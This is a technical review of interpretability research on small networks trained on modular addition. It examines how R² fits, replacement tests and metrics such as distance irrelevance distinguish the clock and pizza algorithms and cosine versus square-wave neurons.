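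McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. If a network adds up m cosines of randomly chosen frequencies, and m is larger than the natural logarithm of p, then the correct answer should lead every other answer by more than 0.156m at least half the time. For p = 113 the logarithm is 4.7, and the main transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which falls from its peak faster than the cosine. This overstates the leads, so the result is better read as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee. Experiments with moduli from 3 to 4,999 roughly follow it, except that plain networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn every frequency. Adding a second layer or a learned embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

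The evidence that training favors cosets in particular is mixed. When the modulus was 66, frequencies that give exact cosets were more common than others in networks of every architecture, and the paper calls this strong evidence for its algorithm. But in 100,000 plain networks for modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, all frequencies were about equally common, as they were for the prime 89. The paper says this result led to the idea of approximate cosets. If the algorithm is supported both when exact-coset frequencies are more common and when they are not, it is hard to see what distribution of frequencies would count against it.

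### The grid and its results

The main experiment covers multilayer perceptrons, transformers with constant attention and transformers with learned attention, each with one to four layers of 1,024 neurons. McCracken and colleagues varied the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the weight decay (how strongly training shrinks them). They used ten learning rates and 16 weight decays, and trained ten networks for each of the 160 combinations, with different starting weights and different splits between training and test pairs. That makes 1,600 networks for every architecture and depth.

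They fitted each first-layer neuron with a degree-one curve of a single frequency. A neuron in a later layer receives input from neurons of every frequency, so its fit is a sum with one degree-one term for each frequency found in the first layer. In transformers, they also allowed waves in a + b. They then replaced the real preactivations with the fitted curves and ran the networks. A combination of settings got a check mark only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy.

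This standard is strict in one respect, because a single wrong answer in one network makes the whole combination fail. Even if every network had a 99% chance of passing, about a tenth of the combinations would fail.

| Networks | Layer | Fitted curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons | First | Degree one, single frequency | Very high R²; check marks across much of the grid |
| Multilayer perceptrons | Second to fourth | Degree one, summed over frequencies | Check marks across much of the grid |
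| Transformers | First | Degree one, single frequency | Very high R² |
| Transformers | Second to fourth | Degree one plus waves in a + b, summed over frequencies | Check marks across much of the grid; neither kind of term is enough alone |

The May 2025 preprint shows the R² values only as colours in heat maps, and its text describes them only as "very high". That isn't precise enough to distinguish a cosine from a triangle wave, which a cosine fits with an R² of 0.986. When McCracken and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they made the same claims in the abstract, in almost the same words.

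A high R² in the first layer is most informative for the transformers with learned attention, because only their preactivations could contain products of the two operands, which a degree-one fit would miss. This is therefore the result that conflicts with earlier work.

The deeper perceptrons are more surprising because ReLU creates waves in a + b in the first layer, which the second layer could easily use. Yet McCracken and colleagues report that they could describe every neuron in every layer with degree-one terms and keep 100% test accuracy. If the last hidden layer needs only waves in a alone and waves in b alone, the final ReLU can combine the operands without help from earlier layers. The extra layers may still be useful. McCracken and colleagues find that deeper networks reach a lower loss with fewer frequencies, and they speculate that these networks repeat the same computation as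 a form of error correction.

Transformers combine the operands earlier. In transformers with two layers of neurons, the share of second-layer neurons best described by degree-one terms varied with the training settings and approached 100% only in a small corner of the grid.

The paper's same-phase formula for the perceptrons is probably shorthand, although it looks like a stricter test. If a neuron's two phases are unrelated, a curve with one shared phase and amplitude explains only half of the variance on average. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found unrelated phases in perceptrons that place the two embeddings side by side, the kind McCracken and colleagues describe, so the formula should have fitted badly if taken literally.

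The better fits in wider networks come from a separate experiment with p = 59, in which McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each architecture at each of four widths, from 512 to 16,384 neurons. A few neurons, which the paper calls fine-tuning neurons, combine several frequencies and do not fit the simple model.

In the appendix's results for a modulus of 66, R² in perceptrons comes much closer to 1 at frequencies 22 and 33 than at most others. The paper attributes this to exact cosets, but any neuron that is periodic at these frequencies automatically gets an R² of 1. A wave of frequency 33 repeats every two steps and a wave of frequency 22 every three, and any pattern that repeats every two or three steps is exactly a constant plus a cosine.

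### One neuron, before and after ReLU

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* contrasts its degree-one fits with the work of Nanda and colleagues, whom it describes as reporting degree-two fits for all neurons, though they reported good fits only for most. Much of the disagreement about degree arises because the two groups fitted different quantities. McCracken and colleagues fitted preactivations, while Nanda and colleagues fitted activations, which their appendix defines as the values after ReLU.

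The idealized neuron from earlier has preactivation x = cos A + cos B and no bias (a constant added before ReLU). Its activation is x/2 + |x|/2. Shifting both angles by half a turn reverses the sign of x but leaves |x| unchanged, so |x| contains no degree-one terms. The activation's degree-one terms are therefore all in x/2, which has a power of 1/4.

To expand the other half, write x as 2 cos((A + B)/2) cos((A − B)/2). Then |x|/2 is the product of |cos((A + B)/2)| and |cos((A − B)/2)|. The series for the absolute value of a cosine is

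|cos u| = (2/π)(1 + ⅔ cos 2u − …),

and multiplying two such series gives

|x|/2 = (4/π²)(1 + ⅔ cos(A + B) + ⅔ cos(A − B) + (2/9)(cos 2A + cos 2B) + …).

The mean square of x is 1, and ReLU halves it. Subtracting the squared mean of the ReLU output, 16/π⁴, leaves a variance of 0.336, which divides as follows.

| Terms in the activation | Power | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
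| cos A and cos B | 0.250 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| cos(A + B) and cos(A − B) | 0.073 | 21.7% | 96.2% |
| cos 2A and cos 2B | 0.008 | 2.4% | 98.6% |
| All higher terms | 0.005 | 1.4% | 100% |

The same neuron is therefore exactly degree one before ReLU and almost exactly degree two after it. McCracken and colleagues would count it as a simple neuron, and it would easily pass the 85% threshold that Nanda and colleagues set for degree-two fits. A bias would change the percentages. A large enough positive bias would keep the neuron always active, so its activation would be degree one as well.

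This is not quite conclusive, because two of the four attention heads in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues also create products of the operands' waves. But one of these heads works almost entirely at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The remaining two heads together pass on plain waves at all five key frequencies. According to their analysis, neurons of frequencies 14, 41 and 42 therefore receive almost purely degree-one input, so ReLU has to create the products.

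There could be a real difference at frequencies 35 and 52, where the fitted attention in the two heads varies by about 0.29 on either side of one half with each operand. If such a head passes on a single cosine, about a quarter of the variance in its output comes from degree-two terms. The plain waves from the other heads dilute this share before it reaches the neurons, but the R² of a degree-one fit to those preactivations should still be visibly below 1. Fitting that transformer's preactivations over the full grid of pairs would test this.

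The evidence favours degree one for at least one transformer with learned attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock algorithm, and analysed all its first-layer neurons of frequency 21 together. Two patterns accounted for more than 99% of the variance in these neurons' preactivations. Plotted against each other, the patterns filled a disc, as expected if each preactivation is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Preactivations that depended only on a + b would also have needed just two patterns, but the plot would have been a circle.

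### What the replacement test establishes

The replacement test, unlike R², changes the neurons' values and checks the effect on the network's answers. If a network still answers every question correctly on the fitted curves, the fitted part is sufficient for full accuracy and no answer depends on the residual. Untouched neurons could compensate for errors in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, but they cannot here because the test replaces a whole layer. The test also uses the network's real output weights, so it would fail if their phases did not match those of the fitted curves.

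For deeper networks, the paper doesn't make clear whether the experimenters replace one layer at a time or all layers at once. This matters because the fitted curves are functions of a and b, so they don't depend on what the previous layer computes. In a multilayer perceptron with four layers, replacing all four at once would give the same answers as replacing only the fourth, so the fits to the first three could be wildly wrong without affecting accuracy.

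Accuracy is a lenient measure because it falls only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one. A post on a related task, *How does a toy 2 digit subtraction transformer predict the 1*, reports both accuracy and loss after preactivations were replaced. For the neurons shown in the post, the fits explained between about 90% and more than 99% of the variance. Accuracy fell only from 99.94% to 99.68%, while the loss nearly doubled, from 0.0181 to 0.0341. The grid of McCracken and colleagues records only whether accuracy stayed at 100%, so it would not show a similar rise in loss.

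A bad fit can pass the test too. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies ReLU networks whose input weights resemble square waves. If a neuron's preactivation is a square wave in a plus a square wave in b, each jumping between −1 and 1, its activation after ReLU contains a wave in a + b of amplitude 4/π², or 0.41. Replacing both square waves with their best-fitting cosines reduces that amplitude to 0.34. The fit has an R² of only 0.81, yet the useful signal keeps 85% of its amplitude. A wide network with well-spread phases would still answer correctly, so the experimenter would learn nothing about the curve's shape.

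The test is easier to pass in wider networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with Gromov's cosine weights and random phases answers correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows, which Gromov had not proved. Errors in individual neurons then matter little in a wide network, and the networks in the grid have 1,024 neurons per layer. In the 100-neuron network of *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs*, replacing most neurons' weights with cosines lowered accuracy.

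McCracken and colleagues also measured this tolerance directly in a network for modulus 91. They multiplied every weight attached to a group of neurons by a random factor, typically between 0.8 and 1.25, and the loss stayed stable. With one-hot inputs, noise of that size would by itself reduce the R² of a perfect cosine to about 0.95.

Replacing real values with idealized ones can make a network more accurate. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* extracted simplified models from the weights of networks partway through training, when their accuracy was still poor. At every modulus tested, the extracted models were far more accurate than the original networks. They matched a method present in the weights, but not how the networks were behaving at the time. Accuracy can't reveal this kind of discrepancy in a network that already scores 100%, because the idealized version can't score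 higher.

The paper does not state which pairs it used to fit the curves, or whether they included the pairs on which it then tested accuracy. It reports test accuracy for the perceptrons, and by default the networks trained on 90% of the pairs. An overlap would matter little, because the curves have too few parameters to memorize the test pairs. With p = 59, a first-layer fit uses four coefficients and a mean to describe 3,481 values, and even a later-layer fit with five frequencies needs only about 30 coefficients. In a first layer without learned attention, the test pairs also contain almost no new information, because each preactivation is the sum of two table entries that also appear in training pairs. Applying the fitted parameters unchanged to a different kind of input would be a harder test, but modular addition with a fixed modulus has no other kind of input.

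The test also can't show how a network computed its preactivations, because the fitted curves replace the attention layer's result. Zhong and colleagues located the difference between adding two angles and averaging two positions in that layer. McCracken and colleagues accept that both kinds of circuit could carry out their abstract algorithm, and compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

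## Whether explained variance can tell two proposed algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues named the two methods for adding on a circle the "clock" and the "pizza". Both give each number a position on the circle, use a few frequencies at once, and give the right answer the highest logit, so finding cosines in a network doesn't show which method it uses. The two methods produce different logits, but a high R² when fitting the clock's formula to a network's logits isn't enough to show that the network uses the clock, because the same formula explains about 81% of the variance in the logits of a perfect pizza.

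### Adding angles and averaging positions

For a single frequency k, the embedding in both methods places each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/p.

The clock is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found in their transformer. It adds the angles of a and b, which requires multiplying their coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

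The result is a new point on the circle, at the angle of the answer. Combining it with the point for each candidate c gives the logit

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The pizza averages the two points. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

so it lies on a line through the centre of the circle. The direction of the line depends only on a + b, and the distance from the centre depends only on a − b. Pairs with the same answer all fall on the same line, and the lines for the p answers divide the disc into slices. Because the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, the network has to ignore the side and double the angle of the line. Absolute values do this almost perfectly, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to a multiple of cos 2t, which explains 99% of its variance. The logit is then

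|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor reduces the scores of pairs whose numbers lie far apart on the circle. With k = 1 and p = 59, the numbers 0 and 29 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. Their scores are less than 3% as large as those of two equal numbers. A pizza network therefore needs other frequencies to handle such pairs.

ReLU neurons can easily produce absolute values, but multiplication is harder for them, and an attention layer that responds to its input can help. Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with constant attention and one with learned attention, both with p = 59. They isolated each circle by keeping only two principal components of the embedding (the main directions in which its vectors vary). On a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain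 values of a − b. The learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% and the learned-attention network 100%. The constant-attention network also had fainter circles at twice the main frequencies, where pairs that are opposite on the main circles lie close together. With all six circles, this network also reached 100%.

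On the isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues first rescaled the logits and the formulas to equal variance, so these shares can differ slightly from a fitted R². The comparison clearly favours the pizza, but it required both formulas. Someone who knew only the clock formula would have seen it explain three quarters of the variance in a network with perfect accuracy, and might reasonably have dismissed the rest as noise.

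### Where the 81% comes from

The pizza logit is the clock logit C = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) multiplied by the envelope E = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. As c runs through the candidates, C takes the same p values for every pair of operands, so E and C vary independently over the p³ logits.

C has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1/2. E is the absolute value of a cosine, so it has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of 1/2. The pizza logits therefore have a mean of 0 and a power of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Least squares fits them with a multiple of C, and the best multiple is the mean of E, or 2/π. The fitted curve has a power of (2/π)² × 1/2 = 2/π², and so

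R² = (2/π²) / (1/4) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

These averages are for continuous curves, but at p = 59 the result is the same to three decimal places. The result is also the same with several frequencies if the fit has a separate coefficient for each, because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal.

The clock formula does this well because it replaces the envelope with its average. The envelope is never negative, so the average captures most of its power. The other 19% of the power comes from the envelope's variation with a − b, which is the only difference between the two formulas.

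Fitting the pizza formula to clock logits gives the same R² as fitting the clock formula to pizza logits. When a fit has one coefficient and both curves have a mean of zero, R² is the squared correlation between the curves, which doesn't depend on which curve is the data. Sager and colleagues ran both fits on synthetic logits and got 0.81 each time.

Their trained networks, which are perceptrons for p = 31, show how misleading a single R² can be. A sum of clock terms explained only 0.57 of the variance in the logits under the standard training method, and 0.42 and 0.90 under two other methods. A threshold low enough to accept the standard networks as clocks would also accept a perfect pizza, but better tests find no sign of a pizza in any of the trained networks.

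### Tests on which the formulas disagree

Sager and colleagues fitted the clock terms first and then added the pizza terms. The larger model contains the smaller one, so the rise in R² is the share of variance that the pizza terms explain and the clock terms can't.

| Logits | R² of clock terms alone | Gain from adding pizza terms |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clock | 1.00 | 0 |
| Synthetic pizza | 0.81 | 0.19 |
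| Random noise | Near 0 | 0.001 |
| Trained networks | 0.42 to 0.90 | At most 0.0012 |

Adding the pizza terms raised R² in the trained networks by about as much as adding any useless terms would. With p = 31, there are 15 frequencies and 29,791 logits. A cosine and a sine for each frequency make 30 terms, which would explain 30/29,791, or about 0.001, of the variance in pure noise. The test could also have detected a pizza even though the clock terms fit poorly. The clock terms explained 57% of the variance in the standard networks. If that were the clock-like part of a pizza, adding the pizza terms would have raised R² by about 0.13. The remaining variance therefore doesn't come from this envelope.

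Zhong and colleagues had already proposed a test that needs no fit. At the correct answer, c = a + b, the clock formula gives 1 for every pair, while the pizza formula gives the envelope. The correct answer's logit should therefore depend on a − b in a pizza but not in a clock. Let L(a, b) be this logit. Then

distance irrelevance = (average, over all differences d, of the standard deviation of L among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs).

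Distance irrelevance is 0 if the difference between the operands fully determines the correct logit, and close to 1 if the difference has no influence. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 in their constant-attention network and 0.85 in the one with learned attention. They describe values up to 0.4 as typical of the pizza algorithm and higher values as typical of the clock algorithm, although they drew the boundary in their plots at 0.6.

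If the correct logits were independent random numbers, distance irrelevance would average about 0.98 at p = 31 and 0.99 at p = 59. Sager and colleagues found values between 0.976 and 0.990 in their main comparison, so the difference between the operands had no detectable influence on the correct logits. Zhong and colleagues found 0.85, well below these averages, which suggests that their example of a clock was not pure.

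Distance irrelevance can mislead when used alone because it is a ratio. The correct logit of a perfect clock doesn't vary, so the formula gives 0/0, and the value for a real clock depends entirely on its imperfections. Suppose all the correct logits in a clock lay between 99 and 101, and the small differences among them followed a − b. Distance irrelevance would be near 0, as in a pizza. The error would show up in the nested fits, because adding the pizza terms would barely raise R².

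Zhong and colleagues also measured gradient symmetricity, the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The two gradients point in the same direction if the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, as the pizza algorithm does. They generally differ in the clock algorithm, because the effect of changing one factor in a product depends on the other factor. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for the constant-attention network and 0.33 for the learned-attention network.

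None of these tests shows that a network that doesn't use the pizza algorithm must use the clock. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments had circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues also trained perceptrons that receive the two embeddings side by side, and these had very high distance irrelevance and a logit pattern similar but not identical to the clock's. The perceptrons of Sager and colleagues also receive their operands side by side. Sager and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the pizza formula, but much weaker evidence that these networks add angles as the clock does.

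### Whether the two are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues count both circuits as versions of their abstract algorithm, and *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* goes further, concluding that the two "are not distinct". Some of this disagreement is about where in the network to look. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza by the pattern in its logits, whatever circuit produces it, whereas their critics rely mostly on the first layer's preactivations.

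There is a good mathematical reason to take the unifying view seriously, because the same kind of neuron can produce either formula. Consider many neurons of one frequency from Gromov's construction, with ReLU in place of the square and input phases α and β. If α = β in every neuron, the preactivation equals

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + α).

The factor that depends on a − b is the same for all the neurons. When their phases are spread evenly around the circle, the other terms cancel and the logits are proportional to the pizza formula. If α and β instead vary independently, all the terms that depend on a − b cancel too, and the logits are proportional to the clock formula.

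A network can therefore have clock logits without multiplying anything before the ReLU. A degree-one fit would have an R² of 1 for every neuron in both cases, and only the relation between the phases would differ. The same effect explains the extra scores that He and colleagues found for 2a and 2b, because a shared lookup table makes the phases equal. With their squared activation, the envelope is cos² rather than |cos|.

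Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues focused on these phases in their December 2025 paper. They prove that if the two phases of every simple neuron are equal, the four columns that rebuild a frequency group's preactivations reduce to two (cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb), and the data points fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group needs all four columns and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They then trained four architectures with p = 59: transformers with constant or learned attention, and perceptrons that add or concatenate the two embeddings. According to the appendix, they trained 703 networks of each.

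For each neuron, the paper records the pair (a, b) that activates it most. When the phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b. The pairs clustered on or near the diagonal in both kinds of transformer and in the adding perceptrons, but were spread widely in the side-by-side perceptrons. The paper compares the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when they are identical. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.034 from each other, and by 0.20 and 0.17 from the side-by-side perceptrons.

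They also compared the shapes of whole groups of neurons with Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids. These are 1, 0, 0 for a disc, 1, 1, 0 for a circle and 1, 2, 1 for a torus. They used networks with one to three layers and 100 random seeds for each type. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs, and the side-by-side perceptrons had tori. From the second layer on, the transformers had discs or circles, and the side-by-side perceptrons had circles.

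This is good evidence that the first layers of the two transformers are very similar, and that learned attention doesn't usually finish adding the angles before the neurons receive their input. It is weaker evidence about the logits, because topology ignores distances. At p = 59, the logits of a perfect pizza at one frequency form a ring whose smallest radius is less than 3% of its largest, while those of a clock form a circle. Both shapes have one piece and one loop, so topology doesn't distinguish them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the software often misses a small hole and reports a disc.

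The theorem rules out the clock's first-layer representation only because it assumes simple neurons, which contain no wave in a + b. The case against that representation therefore depends on the degree-one fits. The phase estimates also assume simple neurons, so they don't test those fits. The paper's appendix reports that some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention transformers contain a second-order wave alongside the degree-one terms. It describes attention as a weak nonlinearity, which suggests that some multiplication occurs before the neurons.

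A small share of the variance could still matter a great deal here. In the published clock network, the disc left less than 1% of the variance at frequency 21 unexplained. A wave in a + b with 14% of the amplitude of each main cosine would account for only 1%. For pairs on opposite sides of the circle, the main cosines cancel, and this wave would be nearly all that remained. Removing it and measuring distance irrelevance again would show whether it helps to produce the clock-like logits.

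The paper also recalculates the two statistics of Zhong and colleagues, using all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of the original 100 random ones. The adding and side-by-side perceptrons fall at opposite extremes, and the two kinds of transformer overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the transformers are close even on these measures. This is fair for distance irrelevance, where the discrepancy between them is 0.21. But for gradient symmetricity the discrepancy is 0.78, compared with 1.35 between the two kinds of perceptron, and they label the difference very strong in their own table.

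Overlap between architectures also doesn't show that the algorithms are the same. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously and found both algorithms, with clocks more common when attention was strong and pizzas more common in wider networks. They even found a pizza with fully learned attention, at a width of 1,024, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156. If an architecture can produce either algorithm, comparing averages across architectures mixes the two. Sorting the networks by their logits, then comparing the phases within each group, would be a better test.

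Sager and colleagues do not cite the December 2025 paper, but the two papers agree where they overlap. Perceptrons with side-by-side inputs tend to learn unrelated phases, which should produce logits without an envelope, and Sager and colleagues found no envelope. The phases therefore seem to explain the difference between the two formulas better than a choice between two separate mechanisms. Whether to call the results one algorithm or two is partly a matter of definition, but the difference matters because a pizza gives almost no signal for opposite pairs at a given frequency.

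### A similar dispute about permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about networks that combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The clock is a special case of this method, because in modular addition the matrices are rotations, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. Chughtai and colleagues applied their account to networks trained on each task and found that which representations a network learned varied from run to run.

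*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead interprets networks trained on permutations of five and six items as coset circuits. One example of a coset is the set of all permutations that move item 1 to position 3. A network can find the answer by computing which of many such sets contain it, just as remainders identify a number.

Explained variance is even less useful for separating these accounts than it is for the clock and the pizza. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 for permutations of five items that move item 1 to position 3, and 0 for all others. Its values are one entry of the 5 × 5 matrices that carry out the permutations. After subtracting the mean, they are an exact linear combination of the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices in one of the group's basic representations. That representation therefore explains 100% of the variance in a neuron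 that only indicates whether a permutation belongs to a coset, so variance concentrated in one representation is consistent with both accounts.

Stander and colleagues analysed the networks with a Fourier transform for permutations, but they also ran ablations and interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, a researcher replaces an internal value with the value the network computes for a different input. If a component tracks only cosets, exchanging its values between two permutations in the same coset should leave the output unchanged. If it also uses other information about the permutation, the output could change, so this intervention can distinguish between accounts that fit the neuron's values equally well.

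McCracken and colleagues judged that the coset results refuted the claim that networks use the representation algorithm for all such tasks. They pointed out that both teams had trained on permutations under identical conditions. But they have a stake in the question, because they conjecture that exact or approximate coset circuits will appear in every task of this kind. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) have since worked towards a common account in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*.

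## What the part left over by the fit does

When a cosine explains 96% of a neuron's variance, R² can't show what the other 4% does. In some networks the residual is noise, and removing it would slightly improve the output. In others it makes up for a weakness in the computation that the main cosines perform.

### A second wave that repairs the pizza

The best-documented case of a useful residual comes from the main model of Yip and colleagues, a transformer for p = 59 with constant attention, 512 neurons and four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). To explain how its neurons produce pizza logits, they began with only the main cosines.

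They treat the layer of neurons as a form of numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron has an input phase φ, which is the same for both operands, and an output phase close to 2φ. Suppose we sort the neurons of one frequency by φ. Each neuron then acts as one rectangle. Its height is the ReLU output multiplied by the cosine in its output weight, and its width depends on the size of its weights. Together, the rectangles approximate

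∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The pizza's envelope, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, is the same for every neuron, so it stays outside the integral.

When Yip and colleagues checked every input, the rectangles missed the integral by 3% to 5% of its typical size. They also derived a guaranteed limit on this error that doesn't require running the network on every pair. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so its height can't change much across a narrow rectangle, and this limits the total error. The guaranteed limits are 48% to 70%, far looser than the actual errors, but any limit below 100% shows that the account gives some information about the layer's output.

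If the integral fully described how the network computes its logits, they should follow the pizza formula. That formula explains 86% of their variance, but the clock formula explains 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy by splitting ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. For the logits that come from |x|/2 alone, the pizza formula explains 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%. The integral therefore describes the |x|/2 part well, and adding the x/2 part makes the clock formula fit better.

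In a network of pure cosines with evenly spread phases, the x/2 part cancels out. Here it carries a second, weaker wave that a single-frequency fit leaves in the residual. The second wave's frequency is nearly always twice the neuron's main frequency. It is 24 for neurons of frequency 12, and 15 for neurons of frequency 22, because 44 and 15 are the same frequency modulo 59. The second wave's phase is close to 2φ + π.

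To see what this wave does, take an idealized neuron with the preactivation

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) − β(cos(2wa + 2φ) + cos(2wb + 2φ)),

where β is the amplitude of the second wave relative to the first, and the minus sign comes from the phase shift of π. The output weight is cos(wc + 2φ). The second wave and the output weight both contain 2φ, so their product includes a term with no phase in it. That term adds up across neurons. Averaged over all phases, the x/2 part contributes

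−(β/2) cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

The main cosines, through |x|/2, contribute

(2/3π) |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the second expression is zero. But cos(w(a − b)) is then −1, so the first expression favours the correct answer by β/2. When a and b are equal, the first expression counts against the correct answer and reduces the pizza's surplus.

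| Positions of a and b on the circle | Average signal per neuron, main cosines only | With a second wave of β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same point | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| A quarter of a circle apart | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0.10 |

(The last column also includes a small loss in the |x|/2 part that the second wave causes.)

A second wave with a fifth of the main wave's amplitude has 4% of its power, so a single-frequency fit to the preactivation has an R² of 0.96. Yip and colleagues found about the same R² for most neurons. Yet in this idealized layer, adding the second wave raises the clock formula's R² on the logits from 0.81 to between 0.97 and 0.98. The pizza formula's R² falls from 1 to about 0.80, below the measured 0.86, so the second waves in the real network are probably somewhat weaker.

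The second wave also suppresses wrong answers. The product cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) is half the sum of cos(w(2a − c)) and cos(w(2b − c)), so subtracting it lowers the scores of 2a and 2b. He and colleagues found that a shared lookup table favours these two wrong answers.

Such a small residual can matter because it is coordinated across neurons. The main model has about 128 neurons per key frequency. With β = 0.2, their second waves add up to a signal of about 13 for an opposite pair. Independent noise of the same power in each neuron would give every neuron the same R² of 0.96, but would typically add up to only about 1.

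Yip and colleagues found the same pattern across 151 networks trained with different random seeds. In about 84% of the neurons, the second-largest frequency was twice the main one, and the phase rule held closely in most cases. In the main model, though, they found no pattern in the phases of the fourth-largest component, so part of the residual may well be noise.

They did not remove the second waves and measure the loss. They say that the network would still work using only |x|/2, which is plausible because other key frequencies can handle pairs that are opposite at one frequency. Their evidence therefore shows that the residual changes the logits in a useful direction, but not that the network needs it to answer correctly.

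### Waves that fade, and neurons with several harmonics

The second waves may be a feature of fairly small networks. McCracken and colleagues found secondary frequencies that faded as layers became wider, and their narrowest layers had 512 neurons, the same number as in Yip and colleagues' model.

This could help explain why Zhong and colleagues found more pizzas in wider networks. If second waves make pizza logits look like clock logits, and wider networks have weaker second waves, then wider networks should look more like pizzas. Nobody seems to have tested this, and McCracken and colleagues do not say whether their secondary frequencies were usually twice the main ones.

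The secondary waves may fade in wider layers because those layers require less of the correction. But each wave could also become smaller while their total effect stays the same, because more neurons contribute to it. Measuring the logits with and without the secondary waves at each width would distinguish between these explanations.

The neurons that McCracken and colleagues call "fine-tuning" neurons combine several harmonics (multiples of one base frequency), and no single cosine fits them well. Of 100,000 plain networks trained for modulus 91, about a quarter contained some. McCracken and colleagues warn that their counts are approximate, because they identified the neurons by the size of their Fourier components, a method that sometimes includes ordinary neurons.

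One group of four fine-tuning neurons contains the frequencies 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7, apparently from strongest to weakest. All six are multiples of 7, so each wave repeats every 13 steps, and the neurons respond only to the remainders of a and b after division by 13. Modulo 91, the last five frequencies are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 times 42. The list is therefore frequency 42 followed by its odd harmonics in decreasing strength, as in a triangle or square wave. The six frequencies may together form one simple wave with corners.

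A single cosine leaves a large, clearly patterned residual in these neurons. But when McCracken and colleagues deleted all the neurons in such a group, accuracy barely changed. This residual is a larger share of the neuron's variance than the second waves described by Yip and colleagues, though there is less evidence that it matters.

### Square waves in place of cosines

A residual can also arise because the weights follow a different curve. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Anand Swaroop trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97 and found that most neurons' input weights roughly followed a square wave, with values near one positive and one negative level and intermediate values only where the sign changed.

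The earlier figure of about 81% for a cosine fitted to a square wave comes from a short calculation. Let the square wave be +1 where cos x is positive and −1 where it is negative, so that its mean square is 1. If we approximate it by k cos x, the mean squared error is

1 − 2k × (mean of |cos x|) + k²/2 = 1 − (4/π)k + k²/2.

The error is smallest at k = 4/π, where it equals 1 − 8/π², so R² is 8/π², or about 0.81. Fitting a clock formula to a pizza gives the same R² because both calculations depend on the mean of |cos x|, which is 2/π.

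Swaroop did not report R². For each neuron he built a square wave and a cosine with the same frequency and phase, and compared their mean squared deviations from the weights. In each of 15 training runs, the comparison favoured the square wave significantly more in neurons with strongly periodic weights than in the rest (p < 0.00001). This is weaker evidence for the square wave than it sounds, because the test compares two groups of neurons and doesn't directly show whether the square wave beats the cosine in the periodic ones. The cosine is also at a disadvantage, because its amplitude is the best match to the square wave, not to the weights.

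The harmonics are more convincing. The third harmonic, at three times the main frequency, has a third of the main amplitude in a square wave and a ninth in a triangle wave. In the wider networks, Swaroop measured about 0.22, halfway between the two, which would fit a wave with flat tops and sloping sides. If the flat parts take up two-thirds of each cycle and straight slopes take up the rest, the third harmonic has exactly 2/9 of the main amplitude, or about 0.22. About 70% of the weights would then lie within 10% of one of the two flat levels, and Swaroop measured 65% to 70%.

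A cosine fitted to that flat-topped wave has an R² of about 0.95, or less with noise. Someone who fitted only cosines could easily conclude that the neurons were cosines.

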